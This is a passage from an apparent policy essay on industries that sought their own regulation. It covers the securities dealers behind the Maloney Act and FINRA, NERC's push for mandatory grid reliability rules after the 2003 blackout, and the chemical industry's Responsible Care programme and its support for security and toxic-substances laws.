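### Who wanted the Maloney Act

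Douglas's arrival revived the idea of a statute, and SEC staff wrote the first draft in November 1937. Senator Francis Maloney of Connecticut introduced the bill in January 1938. It let associations of dealers register with the SEC and discipline their members, and it gave the SEC more power to regulate dealers directly.

Leaders of the Conference supported the part of the bill on associations but asked the Senate to drop the SEC's direct powers entirely. The bill would give them a legal way to discipline dealers who undercut their standards, under rules that bankers themselves would write. Direct regulation threatened to take away that control. They withdrew their main objections after senators and the SEC agreed to narrow the new powers.

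The Investment Bankers Association, whose membership overlapped heavily with the Conference's, bargained for longer. It endorsed the bill in March 1938 but demanded further changes, including one that would let the SEC expel a dealer from an association only for "willful" violations of the 1934 law. In May its governors warned that the bill as it stood would hinder the flow of capital into industry.

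Some dealers were even less willing to support the bill. A group in New England formed to seek changes and refused to advocate the Senate's version. It worried about the penalties dealers would face, including lawsuits from customers. Dealers in municipal bonds, which cities and other local governments issue, opposed the bill outright, and the Senate exempted them from most of it. The New York Security Dealers Association, by contrast, approved the bill almost as it stood in early February.

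The industry's public endorsements of the bill are weak evidence of what it wanted, because the SEC pressed for them. On February 17 SEC staff told the Conference that they were inclined to ask Maloney to withdraw the bill unless a group representing the industry asked for its passage, and implied that the withdrawal would bring unfavourable publicity. Within two weeks both the Conference and the Investment Bankers Association had telegraphed their support. The earlier plan is better evidence, because the bankers had asked for legal backing when Congress was unlikely to grant it and the SEC was making no such threat. Like the fire insurers, the bankers wanted the state's help in binding other firms and worked hard to limit what the state could do to them.

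The Maloney Act, which became law in June 1938, allowed a registered association to forbid its members to give non-member dealers better terms than they gave the general public. This restored much of what the bankers had removed from their plan. Suppose a bond sells to the public for $100 and member dealers can buy it from the issuing syndicate for $98. A member makes $2 by reselling it, but a non-member has to pay $100 and makes nothing. The Act also overrode conflicting federal laws, so members could enforce this rule without risking an antitrust suit.

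A dealer could still refuse to join, but a firm that lived by reselling new issues would now lose nearly all its income from them if it stayed out. The Conference reorganised itself as the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD), registered with the SEC in August 1939, and had 2,616 member firms by the end of the year. The law's drafters had expected several associations, perhaps one for each region, but no competitor appeared. Firms therefore could not escape the NASD's discipline by joining a more lenient body.

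### How FINRA works now

In 1983 Congress began requiring firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to a registered association. In 2007 the NASD merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange and became FINRA. A broker that leaves FINRA has to close its brokerage business.

FINRA oversees more than 3,000 firms. Industry fees fund its $1.3 billion budget, which is almost as large as the SEC's (Thomas, 2026). A majority of its directors must be independent of the industry, and its rules have the force of law once the SEC approves them. Thomas's *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* proposes a similar body for AI developers.

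FINRA examines firms, investigates suspected violations and brings charges before its own hearing officers. It can fine firms and brokers, order them to compensate customers, and suspend or permanently bar them from the industry. Anyone it punishes can appeal first within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

These appeals can take a long time. The New Civil Liberties Alliance's *NCLA Asks Fourth Circuit to Shutter FINRA’s Illegal ‘Private’ Enforcement Regime* (2026) describes the case of Frank Black, a North Carolina broker. FINRA took four years to investigate him and impose sanctions of more than $70,000. The SEC took another four to decide his appeal, and a partial rehearing and second appeal added two more. The Alliance is campaigning against FINRA's powers and chose a case that suits its argument, but ten years is a long wait for a court, whatever one thinks of those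 powers.

Compulsory membership did not stop powerful members from misbehaving. In 1994 researchers noticed that dealers on Nasdaq, the electronic stock market that the NASD then ran, rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar. The gap between their buying and selling prices was therefore usually at least a quarter. An investor who bought and sold 1,000 shares paid $125 more than if the gap had been an eighth. After the scandal the SEC required more diversity on the governing board and reserved some seats for the public.

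Bernard Madoff, who ran a brokerage firm and had been chairman of Nasdaq, confessed in 2008 to a decades-long fraud. FINRA responded by creating an office for whistleblowers. But the SEC had also missed the fraud, despite several detailed warnings, so a public agency in FINRA's place might have done no better.

Thomas points out that the SEC has repeatedly compared the system with alternatives and judged that its expertise, flexibility and low cost outweigh the risk of capture by industry. That judgement deserves some weight, although the SEC would have to take on much of FINRA's work if it decided otherwise. Other complaints remain unresolved, including that FINRA is not transparent enough and has a conflict of interest because it spends the fines it collects. In July 2026 FINRA appeared open to outside recommendations for changing its enforcement process, according to Law360's *FINRA Report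 Signals Quicker, Clearer Enforcement Ahead*.

### The constitutional limit

Under the private nondelegation doctrine, the US Constitution bars the government from giving a private party unsupervised public power. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces the doctrine to two disputes over coal. In 1936 the Supreme Court struck down a law that took wages and hours agreed between the largest producers and their workers and imposed them on the whole industry. The Court objected that the law let some companies regulate their competitors. Four years later it upheld a revised law because boards of producers could only propose prices, which a federal commission could reject or change.

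The Court applied the same test in 2025 to a private company that helps the Federal Communications Commission run a telephone subsidy fund. It held that a private body may make recommendations if they cannot take effect without the agency's approval, even if the agency readily gives it. Most of FINRA's rulemaking passes this test easily. Its disciplinary work is harder to defend because FINRA can investigate and charge a firm without asking the SEC.

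The leading case involves Alpine Securities, a brokerage firm in Salt Lake City. In 2022 a FINRA panel found that Alpine had misused customers' money and charged them unfair prices, and ordered it permanently removed from the industry. Alpine appealed within FINRA and sued. In April 2023, while the appeal was pending, FINRA accused the firm of breaking an earlier order more than 35,000 times and began a faster proceeding to expel it. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it.

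Alpine argued that FINRA's structure is unconstitutional whether FINRA is private or part of the government. In its view, if FINRA is private, Congress has given it too much unsupervised power, and if it is part of the government, its hearing officers are federal officers who were not appointed as the Constitution requires. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington ruled only that FINRA could not expel Alpine before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024) explains that the majority did not decide the appointments question. Judge Justin Walker would have halted the whole expedited proceeding.

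The Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's case on June 2, 2025. Quinn Emanuel's *FINRA Under Fire* notes that FINRA proposed the same day to require SEC review before such an expulsion takes effect. In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell dismissed the rest of the suit. AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine’s Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority* reports that she held FINRA to be a private body that "is subordinate to the SEC" at all times. Alpine's claim to a jury trial was outside her jurisdiction. The firm told Financial Planning that it would appeal.

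Other judges have been more sympathetic to FINRA's critics. Also in 2026, a federal appeals court in Cincinnati rejected a challenge by Eric Smith, whom FINRA had barred for life, because he had not first raised his constitutional claims with the SEC. But the majority added that he might otherwise have been entitled to a jury. Judge Eric Murphy went further in a separate opinion. FINRA defends its private hearings by citing a long tradition in which brokers chose to join an exchange and accepted its discipline. Murphy observed that brokers have had no such choice since 1983 and questioned whether Congress can make people give up a jury trial to work as brokers.

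Compulsory membership is both the main source of FINRA's strength and a reason for courts to doubt its legality. The 1938 Act stopped short of requiring membership, so a dealer who accepted the NASD's discipline had at least formally agreed to it. Congress weakened that defence in 1983 when it removed the last way to avoid membership. The firms and brokers bringing these cases have been charged or punished by FINRA, and they have much more to gain from a successful challenge than firms in good standing.

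The Supreme Court may soon clarify the limit in a case about horseracing. A 2020 law lets a private authority write and enforce rules on doping and track safety under the FTC's supervision. Two appeals courts disagreed about the authority's enforcement powers. The court in Cincinnati upheld the law because the government can review the authority's penalties and the FTC could tighten its supervision. A court in New Orleans found that review at the end of a case comes too late, since the authority can investigate and punish people without the FTC's permission. In early December 2026 the justices were about to consider whether to take the case, according to the Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause*.

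If the justices agreed with the New Orleans court, FINRA's enforcement would also be at legal risk, because FINRA too begins cases without a public official's approval. Congress could require the SEC to approve each case in advance. The SEC would then need many more investigators and lawyers, and would do much of the work that Douglas had wanted to leave to the industry.

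## Electricity reliability standards in North America

In the late 1990s the North American electricity industry asked Congress for a self-regulatory organisation much like the one that became FINRA. The industry's existing standard-setting body, the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC), could not punish a company for breaking its rules on running the power grid. Congress granted the request in 2005, two years after a blackout that began in Ohio and reached New York and Ontario.

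### How one company can black out its neighbours

Three separate power grids cover most of the United States and Canada. In *Prepared Testimony of David N. Cook* (2001), NERC's general counsel described each as a single very large machine. Operators can rarely choose which line power takes, because it spreads over every available path. When one line fails, its load shifts immediately to the others, which may fail too if overloaded. In 1996 a tree touched a line in Idaho and started an outage that reached San Francisco, Los Angeles and the desert Southwest.

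The main safeguard is a rule engineers call N-1, which requires an operator to run the system so that it would survive the loss of its most important line or generator. Suppose three identical lines, each safe up to 100 megawatts, carry power into a city. If a company sends 200 megawatts across them and one line fails, the other two carry 100 each, which is their limit. If it sends 240, each line carries 80 until one fails, and then the other two must carry 120 each, which is more than they can safely handle. The company earns money on the extra 40 megawatts as long as no line fails, but its neighbours share the damage if one does.

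A company can also take more power from the grid than it has arranged to buy, which makes other companies' generators work harder. Senator Frank Murkowski described a Midwestern utility that took power it had no right to during a hot spell in the summer of 1999, without telling the other utilities on the grid (Congressional Record, 2000). He said this came close to endangering supplies in several states, but the utility paid no penalty.

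### Peer pressure among monopolies

Utilities began writing voluntary operating guides together in 1962. After a blackout across the Northeast in 1965, members of Congress introduced a bill to give the Federal Power Commission, then the national energy regulator, a central role in keeping the grid reliable. Cook said the industry formed NERC in response, in 1968, and Congress never passed the bill. NERC's creation therefore forestalled legislation, although the regulator had some part in it. *Evolution of Electric Reliability Organization Model* (First and Faugust, 2025) traces NERC to the Commission's own recommendations.

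A 1977 blackout in New York City led Congress to give the federal government the power to propose voluntary standards. According to NERC, the government never used that power.

NERC's members were regional councils of utilities, which relied on peer pressure to get companies to comply. The Secretary of Energy Advisory Board's *Maintaining Bulk-Power Reliability Through Use of a Self-Regulating Organization* (1998), written by a federal task force, explains why peer pressure had generally been enough. Utilities could recover the cost of reliability through the regulated prices they charged, and they treated each other's costs reciprocally. A utility with its own service area also had little reason to fear that a less careful competitor would take its customers.

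In the 1990s federal policy opened the wholesale power market to competition. Power transactions between regions rose from 25,000 in 1995 to 2 million in 2000, according to industry figures reported in the trade article *NERC's plan to set electric grid standards raises questions* (Thomas, 2001). Companies that had helped each other were now competitors, and many could no longer count on regulated prices to cover the cost of precautions. Cook testified that violations were becoming more common and more serious, and that some companies had decided it was cheaper to break the rules than to follow them.

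NERC was asking for enforcement powers at the time, so it had a reason to stress the violations. But the incentive it described is the same as in the two-firm example. The grid made the problem worse because a utility that ignored NERC's rules stayed connected and still benefited when other utilities followed them.

### NERC asks for a law

In October 1996, after two large outages in the West that summer, NERC's chairman, Richard Grossi, sent a letter titled "A Call to Action". Public Utilities Fortnightly reported that the board voted unanimously the following January to make NERC's policies mandatory for the regional councils, which until then had owed only their "best efforts". The board said peer pressure would not be enough. However, it was unclear whether NERC could legally bind anyone without an Act of Congress.

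Two panels then studied the problem. One was a group of outside experts that NERC convened in August 1997. The other was the federal task force, chaired by former congressman Philip Sharp, which reported to the Secretary of Energy. Both recommended that an industry body issue mandatory rules under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), the successor to the Federal Power Commission. Sharp's group took as its model the securities industry, where it thought this approach had been fairly successful. It warned that such a body might neglect the public, especially on policy rather than engineering questions, and wanted a governing structure that no single part of the industry could dominate. Its final report in September 1998 made 28 recommendations, 15 of them about turning NERC into the new organisation.

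NERC had practical arguments against handing the job to FERC. About a third of US transmission lines and equipment belonged to cities, cooperatives, federal agencies and other owners outside FERC's jurisdiction. Canadians would not have accepted rules written by American officials for their part of the grid. FERC also lacked the engineers, while hundreds of industry volunteers already worked on NERC's standards. These arguments were true, but they also served the interests of NERC, which expected to become the new regulator.

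NERC's board approved a draft bill in February 1999, after disputes over the role of the regional councils and the division of authority between the states and the federal government. Its supporters included the energy trader Enron, the Edison Electric Institute (which represents investor-owned utilities), and associations of public and cooperative utilities, independent generators and large customers.

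These groups wanted different things from a law. Independent generators complained that utilities used reliability as an excuse to keep them off the lines, and many distrusted a standard-setting body outside FERC's control. For them, a law would restrain the established utilities as well as bind everyone to the rules. The 2000 version of the bill also offered companies some legal protection, since courts would presume that those following it had complied with antitrust law unless someone proved otherwise.

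The Senate passed the bill without objection on June 30, 2000, but it died in the House. Hardly anyone opposed mandatory rules in principle, but legislators and lobbyists wanted to use a popular measure to pass less popular ones. Two senior House Republicans, Thomas Bliley and Joe Barton, were still negotiating over a broader bill on retail electricity, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Electricity legislation goes to US House* (2000). Murkowski himself would have preferred a comprehensive law. Ron Greenhalgh, an engineer with the rural cooperatives' association, told Thomas that buyers and suppliers of power feared a separate reliability law would weaken the case for the other reforms.

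NERC tried to manage without Congress. In 2001 it replaced its 47-member board, which had included owners of transmission lines, with ten independent directors. It also asked the ten regional councils to sign contracts that would allow financial penalties. Seven signed or agreed to sign, but the southeastern council reportedly voted against signing. The councils still had to persuade individual companies to accept the penalties, and had no recourse against those that refused.

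The plan met more open opposition than the bill had. Regulators from Pennsylvania, Delaware, Maryland and Washington, DC, complained that the proposed agreement never defined reliability and gave states no meaningful role. They wanted the right to opt out of standards that did not suit their region. Craig Glazer of PJM, which runs the Mid-Atlantic grid, worried that NERC would become a regulator without accountability. That objection applied to a private body that issued fines by contract, and FERC's supervision would have partly addressed it.

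### FirstEnergy and the 2003 blackout

At 2:14 p.m. on August 14, 2003, control room computers began to fail at FirstEnergy, which ran the grid in northern Ohio. Between 3:05 and 3:57, the company lost three high-voltage lines because it had let trees grow too close to them. Another major line failed at about 4:06. By 4:12, the collapse had broken parts of the northeastern grid into isolated sections. The blackout affected about 50 million people, some of whom waited four days for power, and cost the United States between $4 billion and $10 billion.

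The U.S. and Canadian governments investigated the blackout together. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) lists seven violations of NERC's standards, four of them by FirstEnergy. After the first of the three lines failed, the company's staff did not return the system to a safe state. They did not adequately notify neighbouring systems of the emergency. They had software to predict the effects of the next failure but did not use it to assess conditions that day. The company's monitoring equipment failed to alert them to important changes.

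The other three violations concerned the organisations meant to monitor a wider area. FirstEnergy's coordinator, the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), used outdated data and did not warn other coordinators of potential problems. MISO and PJM lacked a proper procedure for handling trouble near their shared border.

Some of the worst failures broke no specific rule. Trees brought down all three lines, but NERC's standards had no requirements for trimming trees. Other standards were vague enough for FirstEnergy to interpret them as allowing inadequate practices. The regional council did not independently check the company's voltage limits, and companies that failed an audit did not have to fix the problem. MISO lacked full authority over FirstEnergy because the company had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners.

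NERC's president, Michehl Gent, believed that the blackout would not have happened if Congress had passed the law when NERC first proposed it. The investigators said only that clear, mandatory standards might have prevented it. Their caution seems right, because FirstEnergy's operators did not understand how bad the situation was that afternoon and so were not knowingly risking a fine. A law could have helped by making the company invest in monitoring and training years earlier, but NERC would also have needed to write clearer rules, including one about trees.

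Even after the blackout, Congress took almost two years to act. The House passed an energy bill containing the reliability provisions by 246 votes to 180 in November 2003. Three days later, senators voted 57 to 40 to end debate on the bill, short of the 60 votes needed (Abel 2003, *Summary of Electricity Provisions in the Conference Report on H.R. 6*). Many senators objected to a clause protecting makers of the fuel additive MTBE from lawsuits.

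Senator Maria Cantwell (2004), in *Stand-Alone Reliability*, tried to get a separate vote on the electricity provisions. She pointed out that the Senate had already approved such rules three times, and complained that tying them to the larger bill was blocking them. A month earlier, a lobbyist for MTBE producers had said that "you can't start carving out pieces of a deal you already made". Congress approved the provisions in July 2005 as part of another energy bill, by 275 to 156 in the House and 74 to 26 in the Senate (Congressional Research Service, 2005).

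### What the 2005 Act does

The Energy Policy Act of 2005 added section 215 to the Federal Power Act, using NERC's draft almost word for word. Under this section, FERC certifies a single organisation to write and enforce reliability standards. The organisation must be independent but give the industry and other interested groups fair representation. It must also let the public comment on its proposals and have impartial procedures for imposing penalties. FERC certified NERC, which became the North American Electric Reliability Corporation.

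NERC drafts standards and submits them to FERC, which sends back any it disapproves of. An approved standard binds the users, owners and operators of the high-voltage grid across the continental United States, including public and cooperative utilities that FERC does not otherwise regulate. NERC can penalise a company that breaks a standard, subject to FERC's review, and can delegate enforcement to regional bodies. FERC approved an initial set of 83 standards, and compliance became mandatory in 2007.

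The law does not cover local distribution lines, where Cook said 80% of power outages occur. States kept control of those.

### Did the largest utilities lead?

The largest utilities seem to have followed NERC's request for legislation more than they led it. First and Faugust credit NERC with leading the work on the legislation, and two expert panels backed the idea. The big investor-owned companies supported it through their trade association, but there is little sign that any of them campaigned for it first. Glazer said in 2001 that NERC was dealing with "stakeholders who like the old system".

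NERC was hardly independent of transmission owners in 1997. They sat on the board that voted unanimously for mandatory compliance, and could presumably have stopped the plan if they had strongly opposed it.

The established utilities had good reasons to accept the law. It would bind new competitors and publicly owned utilities to rules that the established companies had helped write and already mostly followed. Section 215 also requires NERC to divide its charges fairly among end users, so electricity customers pay for the regulator. In terms of the two-firm example, the utilities could expect a low k. Competition had also made federal supervision more attractive to them than relying on each other's goodwill.

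### Fines and drafting since 2007

NERC's system now penalises large companies. In 2013 American Electric Power, whose grid in Ohio borders FirstEnergy's, received a $225,000 penalty for ten violations. According to White & Case's *NERC Case Notes*, four of them posed a serious and substantial risk to the grid. The company had cooperated and concealed nothing. Even so, the penalty averages $22,500 per violation, which is unlikely to worry one of the country's largest utilities. Any deterrent effect of fines this size probably comes from the investigation and bad publicity that accompany them.

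First and Faugust describe a shift from rigid enforcement, in which every violation required extensive paperwork, to a focus on the most serious risks. They think the model has adapted well while keeping meaningful federal oversight. Both are FERC lawyers, so they know the system closely but are not neutral about it.

It is hard to tell whether the grid has become more reliable. The blackouts that prompted the main reforms came in 1965, 1977, 1996 and 2003, so even ten years without another would be weak evidence that the law worked. Violation counts are also difficult to interpret, since NERC will find more if it inspects companies more closely.

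The main criticism of the arrangement is that the industry still drafts the rules. The blackout investigators had complained that NERC made decisions by member vote and had no structural independence from the industry. NERC and the industry's reliability experts had known that some standards were too vague, but were slow to fix them. The 2005 Act added FERC as a public supervisor but left the drafting to NERC. FERC can order changes or reject a weak standard, but NERC writes the next draft.

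Cook defended this system in 2001 by arguing that it would not be cost-effective for FERC to acquire the necessary expertise. That argument is weaker now because FERC set up an Office of Electric Reliability after the Act passed, so it can rely less on the utilities' engineers to judge whether the utilities' rules are strict enough.

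## Chemical manufacturers and Responsible Care

In the 1980s chemical companies found that an accident at one company's plant could hurt all of them. In December 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Industry polls showed that Americans did not distinguish between chemical companies unless they lived within a few miles of a plant. King and Lenox report in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990.

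The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main trade association, responded with a private standard called Responsible Care. It became the American Chemistry Council in 2000. The association's members, about 180 firms by the late 1990s, made most of the industry's output. It wanted to improve their conduct and reputation. *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities* (Lenox 2003) notes that the association also said it wanted to forestall regulation.

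### Codes without penalties

Members ratified Responsible Care in October 1989, and the association made it a condition of membership. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered emergency planning with neighbours, pollution, worker health, fire and leak prevention, transport, and product safety after sale.

The codes listed the procedures companies had to have but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for example, required continuing reductions in waste but did not specify how large. King and Lenox point out that a firm could comply by using less paper in its offices.

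Each company assessed its own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. The association's policy was to expel firms that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so by 2000, when King and Lenox published their study. One board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The board was made up of executives from member companies, and it had little room for harsher penalties because of antitrust law and because members could leave. The association relied instead on embarrassment, for instance by showing chief executives at closed meetings how their companies compared.

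Outsiders could test one requirement, that members make their environmental and safety policies public. In 1992 the Public Interest Research Group, a campaign organisation, telephoned 192 plants belonging to members with nine questions about those policies. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2014), in *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, report that 58% responded and that 17% of those, or about 19 plants, answered every question. In 1996 the association introduced reviews by other companies in the industry, but these were not audits and did not look for breaches of regulations. When the campaigners repeated their test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were able and willing to share the information that the programme required.

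### Did members pollute less?

King and Lenox measured the programme's effect using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of factories' toxic emissions. Their sample covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 chemical firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these were large and owned about a third of the facilities. The researchers weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with those expected of a facility of its size in the same line of business.

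The firms that joined were larger and better known than the others, but they also polluted more than was typical for their line of business. After joining, they improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, but few firms joined or left during the period, so that test had little power to detect a difference.

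The industry cut its toxic emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members began cutting faster, while members continued at about their old pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to firms outside it, in which case it would have helped reduce their emissions. They also warn that members may simply have reported their emissions more carefully.

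A further difficulty is that firms chose whether to join. If those that expected trouble cutting their pollution were more likely to join, the programme would look less effective than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to correct for this with data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. One of their methods uses the circumstances of a firm's other plants. An earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure makes Dow clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining the programme costs the whole company less, but the pressure gives Dow no direct reason to cut pollution in Louisiana. Pressure in New Jersey can therefore help isolate the effect of membership on the Louisiana plant, as long as cleaner technology does not spread from one plant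 to the other.

On average, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across the whole sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of that decline. The earlier version, which used a smaller sample, also found no improvement among members, but it found an increase in only some of its analyses. The evidence that members did no better than other firms is therefore much stronger than the evidence that the programme raised their pollution.

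Such a programme could plausibly do harm. King and Lenox describe membership as a smoke screen that makes companies look alike. A dirty firm that joins gets some of the credit earned by cleaner members, and campaigners and regulators who cannot tell the firms apart may put less pressure on it.

### Outside audits, accidents and share prices

The association approved audits by independent certifiers in June 2002. Members had to obtain certification from 2005, complete the first round by the end of 2007 and renew their certification every three years. Li and colleagues say that by 2002 federal regulation had caught up with the codes and companies were distancing themselves from the programme. Research may have helped too, since King writes for the Tuck School of Business that a federal report credited his work with Lenox with directly helping to improve the programme. The association's membership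 fell from about 180 in 2001 to 128 in 2005. Mergers could account for much of the fall, though some firms may have left to avoid paying for an audit.

Certification seems to have worked better on pollution than on safety. Li and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Vidovic, Khanna and Michael Delgado, which found that members' pollution fell relative to other firms' after audits began. Li and colleagues' own study covered 1,460 facilities owned by 956 firms from 1995 to 2010, and compared the change in accidents at members' facilities with the change at similar facilities outside the programme. Certification had no statistically significant effect on either total work-related accidents or fatal ones.

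Members may already have made the easier safety improvements. In *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran studied accidents that killed at least one person or put three in hospital. Li and colleagues report that members in that study had fewer accidents than non-members between 1988 and 2001. They found no such advantage in the later period, with or without audits, and suggest that only the early members benefited or that the rest of the industry caught up.

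The two studies by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger found more pollution but fewer accidents under the same programme over the same years. This may be because companies have good reason to follow advice on preventing explosions, which can kill their own workers and destroy their equipment. They have less reason to cut routine emissions, because much of the harm falls on other people.

Investors also responded to the programme. The Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business* describes research published in 2008 by Michael Barnett and King on share prices after chemical accidents. Companies with operations related to those of the firm at fault lost value in the following days, but these losses were much smaller after Responsible Care began. King worries that regulators and the public may give such programmes "undue credence". That concern seems justified for pollution, but if members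 really were having fewer accidents, investors may have been partly right to trust the programme. They may also have expected it to prevent costly regulation.

### Asking for a security law

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the danger that terrorists might release or steal toxic chemicals became a national issue. Senator Jon Corzine of New Jersey introduced a bill that would have regulated, among other things, plants' equipment and raw materials. The association's president, Frederick L. Webber, opposed much of the bill in testimony that November. In *Statement of Frederick L. Webber*, he argued that it duplicated existing laws and could make a company criminally responsible for a terrorist attack on its own plant. According to EHS Today's *Government Has Failed to Assess Terrorist Threat to Chemical Plants*, the association led the campaign against the bill.

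In June 2002 the association added a Security Code to Responsible Care. Members had to rank their sites by risk, assess their weak points and fix them. Outsiders whom the local community trusted, such as firefighters or police, then checked the physical improvements. By 2003 the association was urging Congress to require every chemical facility to do the same kind of work and to give the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) strong enforcement powers. Jack Gerard, a later president of the association, acknowledged in ISHN's *Chemical manufacturers call for tougher security steps* that industries rarely ask for more oversight.

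Free riders are the best-documented reason for the change. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that association members ran only about 1,000, or 7%, of the facilities that had to file federal plans for chemical accidents. That total includes many facilities of businesses that store dangerous chemicals but don't make them. In *Testimony of Martin J. Durbin* (2005), Durbin told the Senate on the association's behalf that its members made about 90% of the country's basic industrial chemicals and had spent more than $2 billion on security since the attacks. He cited a DHS official's estimate that about a fifth of high-risk facilities had not taken comparable steps.

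DuPont, one of the largest members, made the same case. Beth Turner, who had co-led the team that wrote the Security Code, said in *Testimony of Beth Turner* (2005) that DuPont had finished improving its highest-priority American sites 9 to 12 months before the association's deadline. She supported a federal law because the government, unlike the association, could make sure that all chemical sites acted.

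A law would also have cost DuPont less than it would have cost a firm that had done nothing. The association asked that DHS be allowed to give members credit for what they had already spent, though Durbin said they did not want a weaker standard than everyone else. Members may therefore have supported a law partly because it would raise their rivals' costs, but firms outside the association did pose a real danger. Lenox found that free riders in the pollution programme tended to be small firms or firms that made few chemicals, and he thought their absence probably did not worry the public much. Security was different because a small company's plant could still hold enough chlorine to kill people nearby.

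State laws were a weaker motive. Durbin warned of a "patchwork of potentially conflicting state efforts", but the association had supported the two state laws he named, in Maryland and New York. Maryland's closely followed the association's own code, so members could have complied easily.

Lost public trust mattered mainly because it made some kind of law likely. In October 2002 the head of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the senior official for homeland security said voluntary efforts were not enough. After that, the association had good reason to help shape a bill instead of just opposing one. It worried most that officials would order companies to redesign their processes. Durbin argued that such orders could move a danger without reducing it, because a plant that stores less of a chemical may need more truck deliveries through the surrounding neighbourhood. Critics replied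 that a fence could not stop a determined attacker. When senators introduced a security bill in December 2005, Gerard complained in Bulk Transporter's *ACC president chides Congress for security planning* (2005) that some members of Congress wanted "extraneous environmental provisions" in it.

### The security rules and their lapse

Congress authorised federal rules in 2006, and DHS set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme the next year. By 2023 the government had classified about 3,200 of the country's roughly 45,000 chemical facilities as high-risk. Each high-risk facility had to write a security plan that met 18 standards, and inspectors could order it to correct any failures. The standards specified the results required but left facilities some choice of methods, as the association had asked.

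The industry continued to support the rules after they took effect. In 2010 the association asked Congress to make them long-term, according to Chemical Online's *Industry Asks For Long-Term Regulation Of Chemical Plant Security* (2010). In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to renew the programme, but Senator Rand Paul blocked quick passage in the Senate and its legal authority expired. Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023) reports Paul's view that companies already have an incentive to protect dangerous chemicals. The companies disagreed, and in Chemistry World's *Six month gap in vetting people with access to high-risk chemicals* the association's president, Chris Jahn, said that he spent much of his time fighting federal overreach but that industry and regulators agreed on this programme.

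Harrell, a critic who had helped conceive the government's separate voluntary programme, gave a less flattering explanation. He told HSToday that the industry loved the rules because the standards never became stricter, compliance costs never rose and the government almost never fined anyone. The few companies it fined were small.

The companies also lost the programme's checks against the government's terrorist watchlist, which had covered about 500,000 people with access to high-risk sites. No association could supply these checks, because companies cannot see the list. In September 2026 GAO's *Chemical Security* reported that officials and companies considered this loss the most serious result of the lapse. Congress had still not revived the programme, and the responsible agency's active staff for chemical security had fallen from 214 in 2024 to 52 in 2025. GAO recommended that the agency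 arrange voluntary checks, but the agency did not agree.

### The 2016 reform of toxic substances law

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 lets the EPA review new chemicals before companies make them and restrict chemicals already in use. The power to restrict existing chemicals proved weak. In 1991 a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, overturned most of the agency's ban on asbestos, and for many years after that the EPA hardly tried to ban anything else under the Act. Congress strengthened the law in 2016 through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act, which the association supported.

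Free riding does little to explain that support, because the 1976 Act already covered every chemical manufacturer. Unlike the security law, the reform did not extend members' duties to outsiders. Customers' loss of trust is a more plausible explanation, because an agency that could not ban asbestos was unlikely to reassure them about other chemicals.

Differing state laws were probably the main reason the association backed the 2016 Act. States had begun to restrict chemicals, and under the Act some EPA decisions preempt state restrictions on the same chemical. Business lawyers still care about preemption. In *Proposed TSCA Amendments*, Marrapese (2026) criticises a Senate proposal for neglecting it while state rules multiply. But the Act's effects and businesses' later concerns are only indirect evidence of the association's motives, and are weaker evidence than its testimony on security.

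Companies became much less happy with the new law once the EPA applied it. Dimitrios Karakitsos, who had been the lead Senate committee aide on chemicals during the negotiations, told a House hearing in January 2026 that Congress had not meant to change how the agency reviewed new chemicals. The agency read the law differently. Mondaq's *House Subcommittee Holds Hearing On Legislation To Modernize TSCA* (2026) reports the association's complaints at the hearing that more than 80% of active reviews had passed the 90-day legal deadline, 60% had lasted over a year, and 70% of its members had introduced new chemicals abroad because of the delays. Another company's witness said that applications had fallen from 593 in 2015 to 154 in 2025. In the two-firm example, this means that k was higher than the companies had expected.

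Tracey Woodruff, a health scientist at the University of California, San Francisco, told the same hearing that the EPA had approved the vast majority of new chemicals submitted since 2016. Staff shortages may also account for some of the delay. Michal Freedhoff, who ran the EPA's chemicals office under President Biden, told senators in March that about a quarter of the agency's employees had left in the past year. National Law Review's *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review* (2026) reports her warning that the Senate proposal could stop the agency from getting data it needs to complete reviews.

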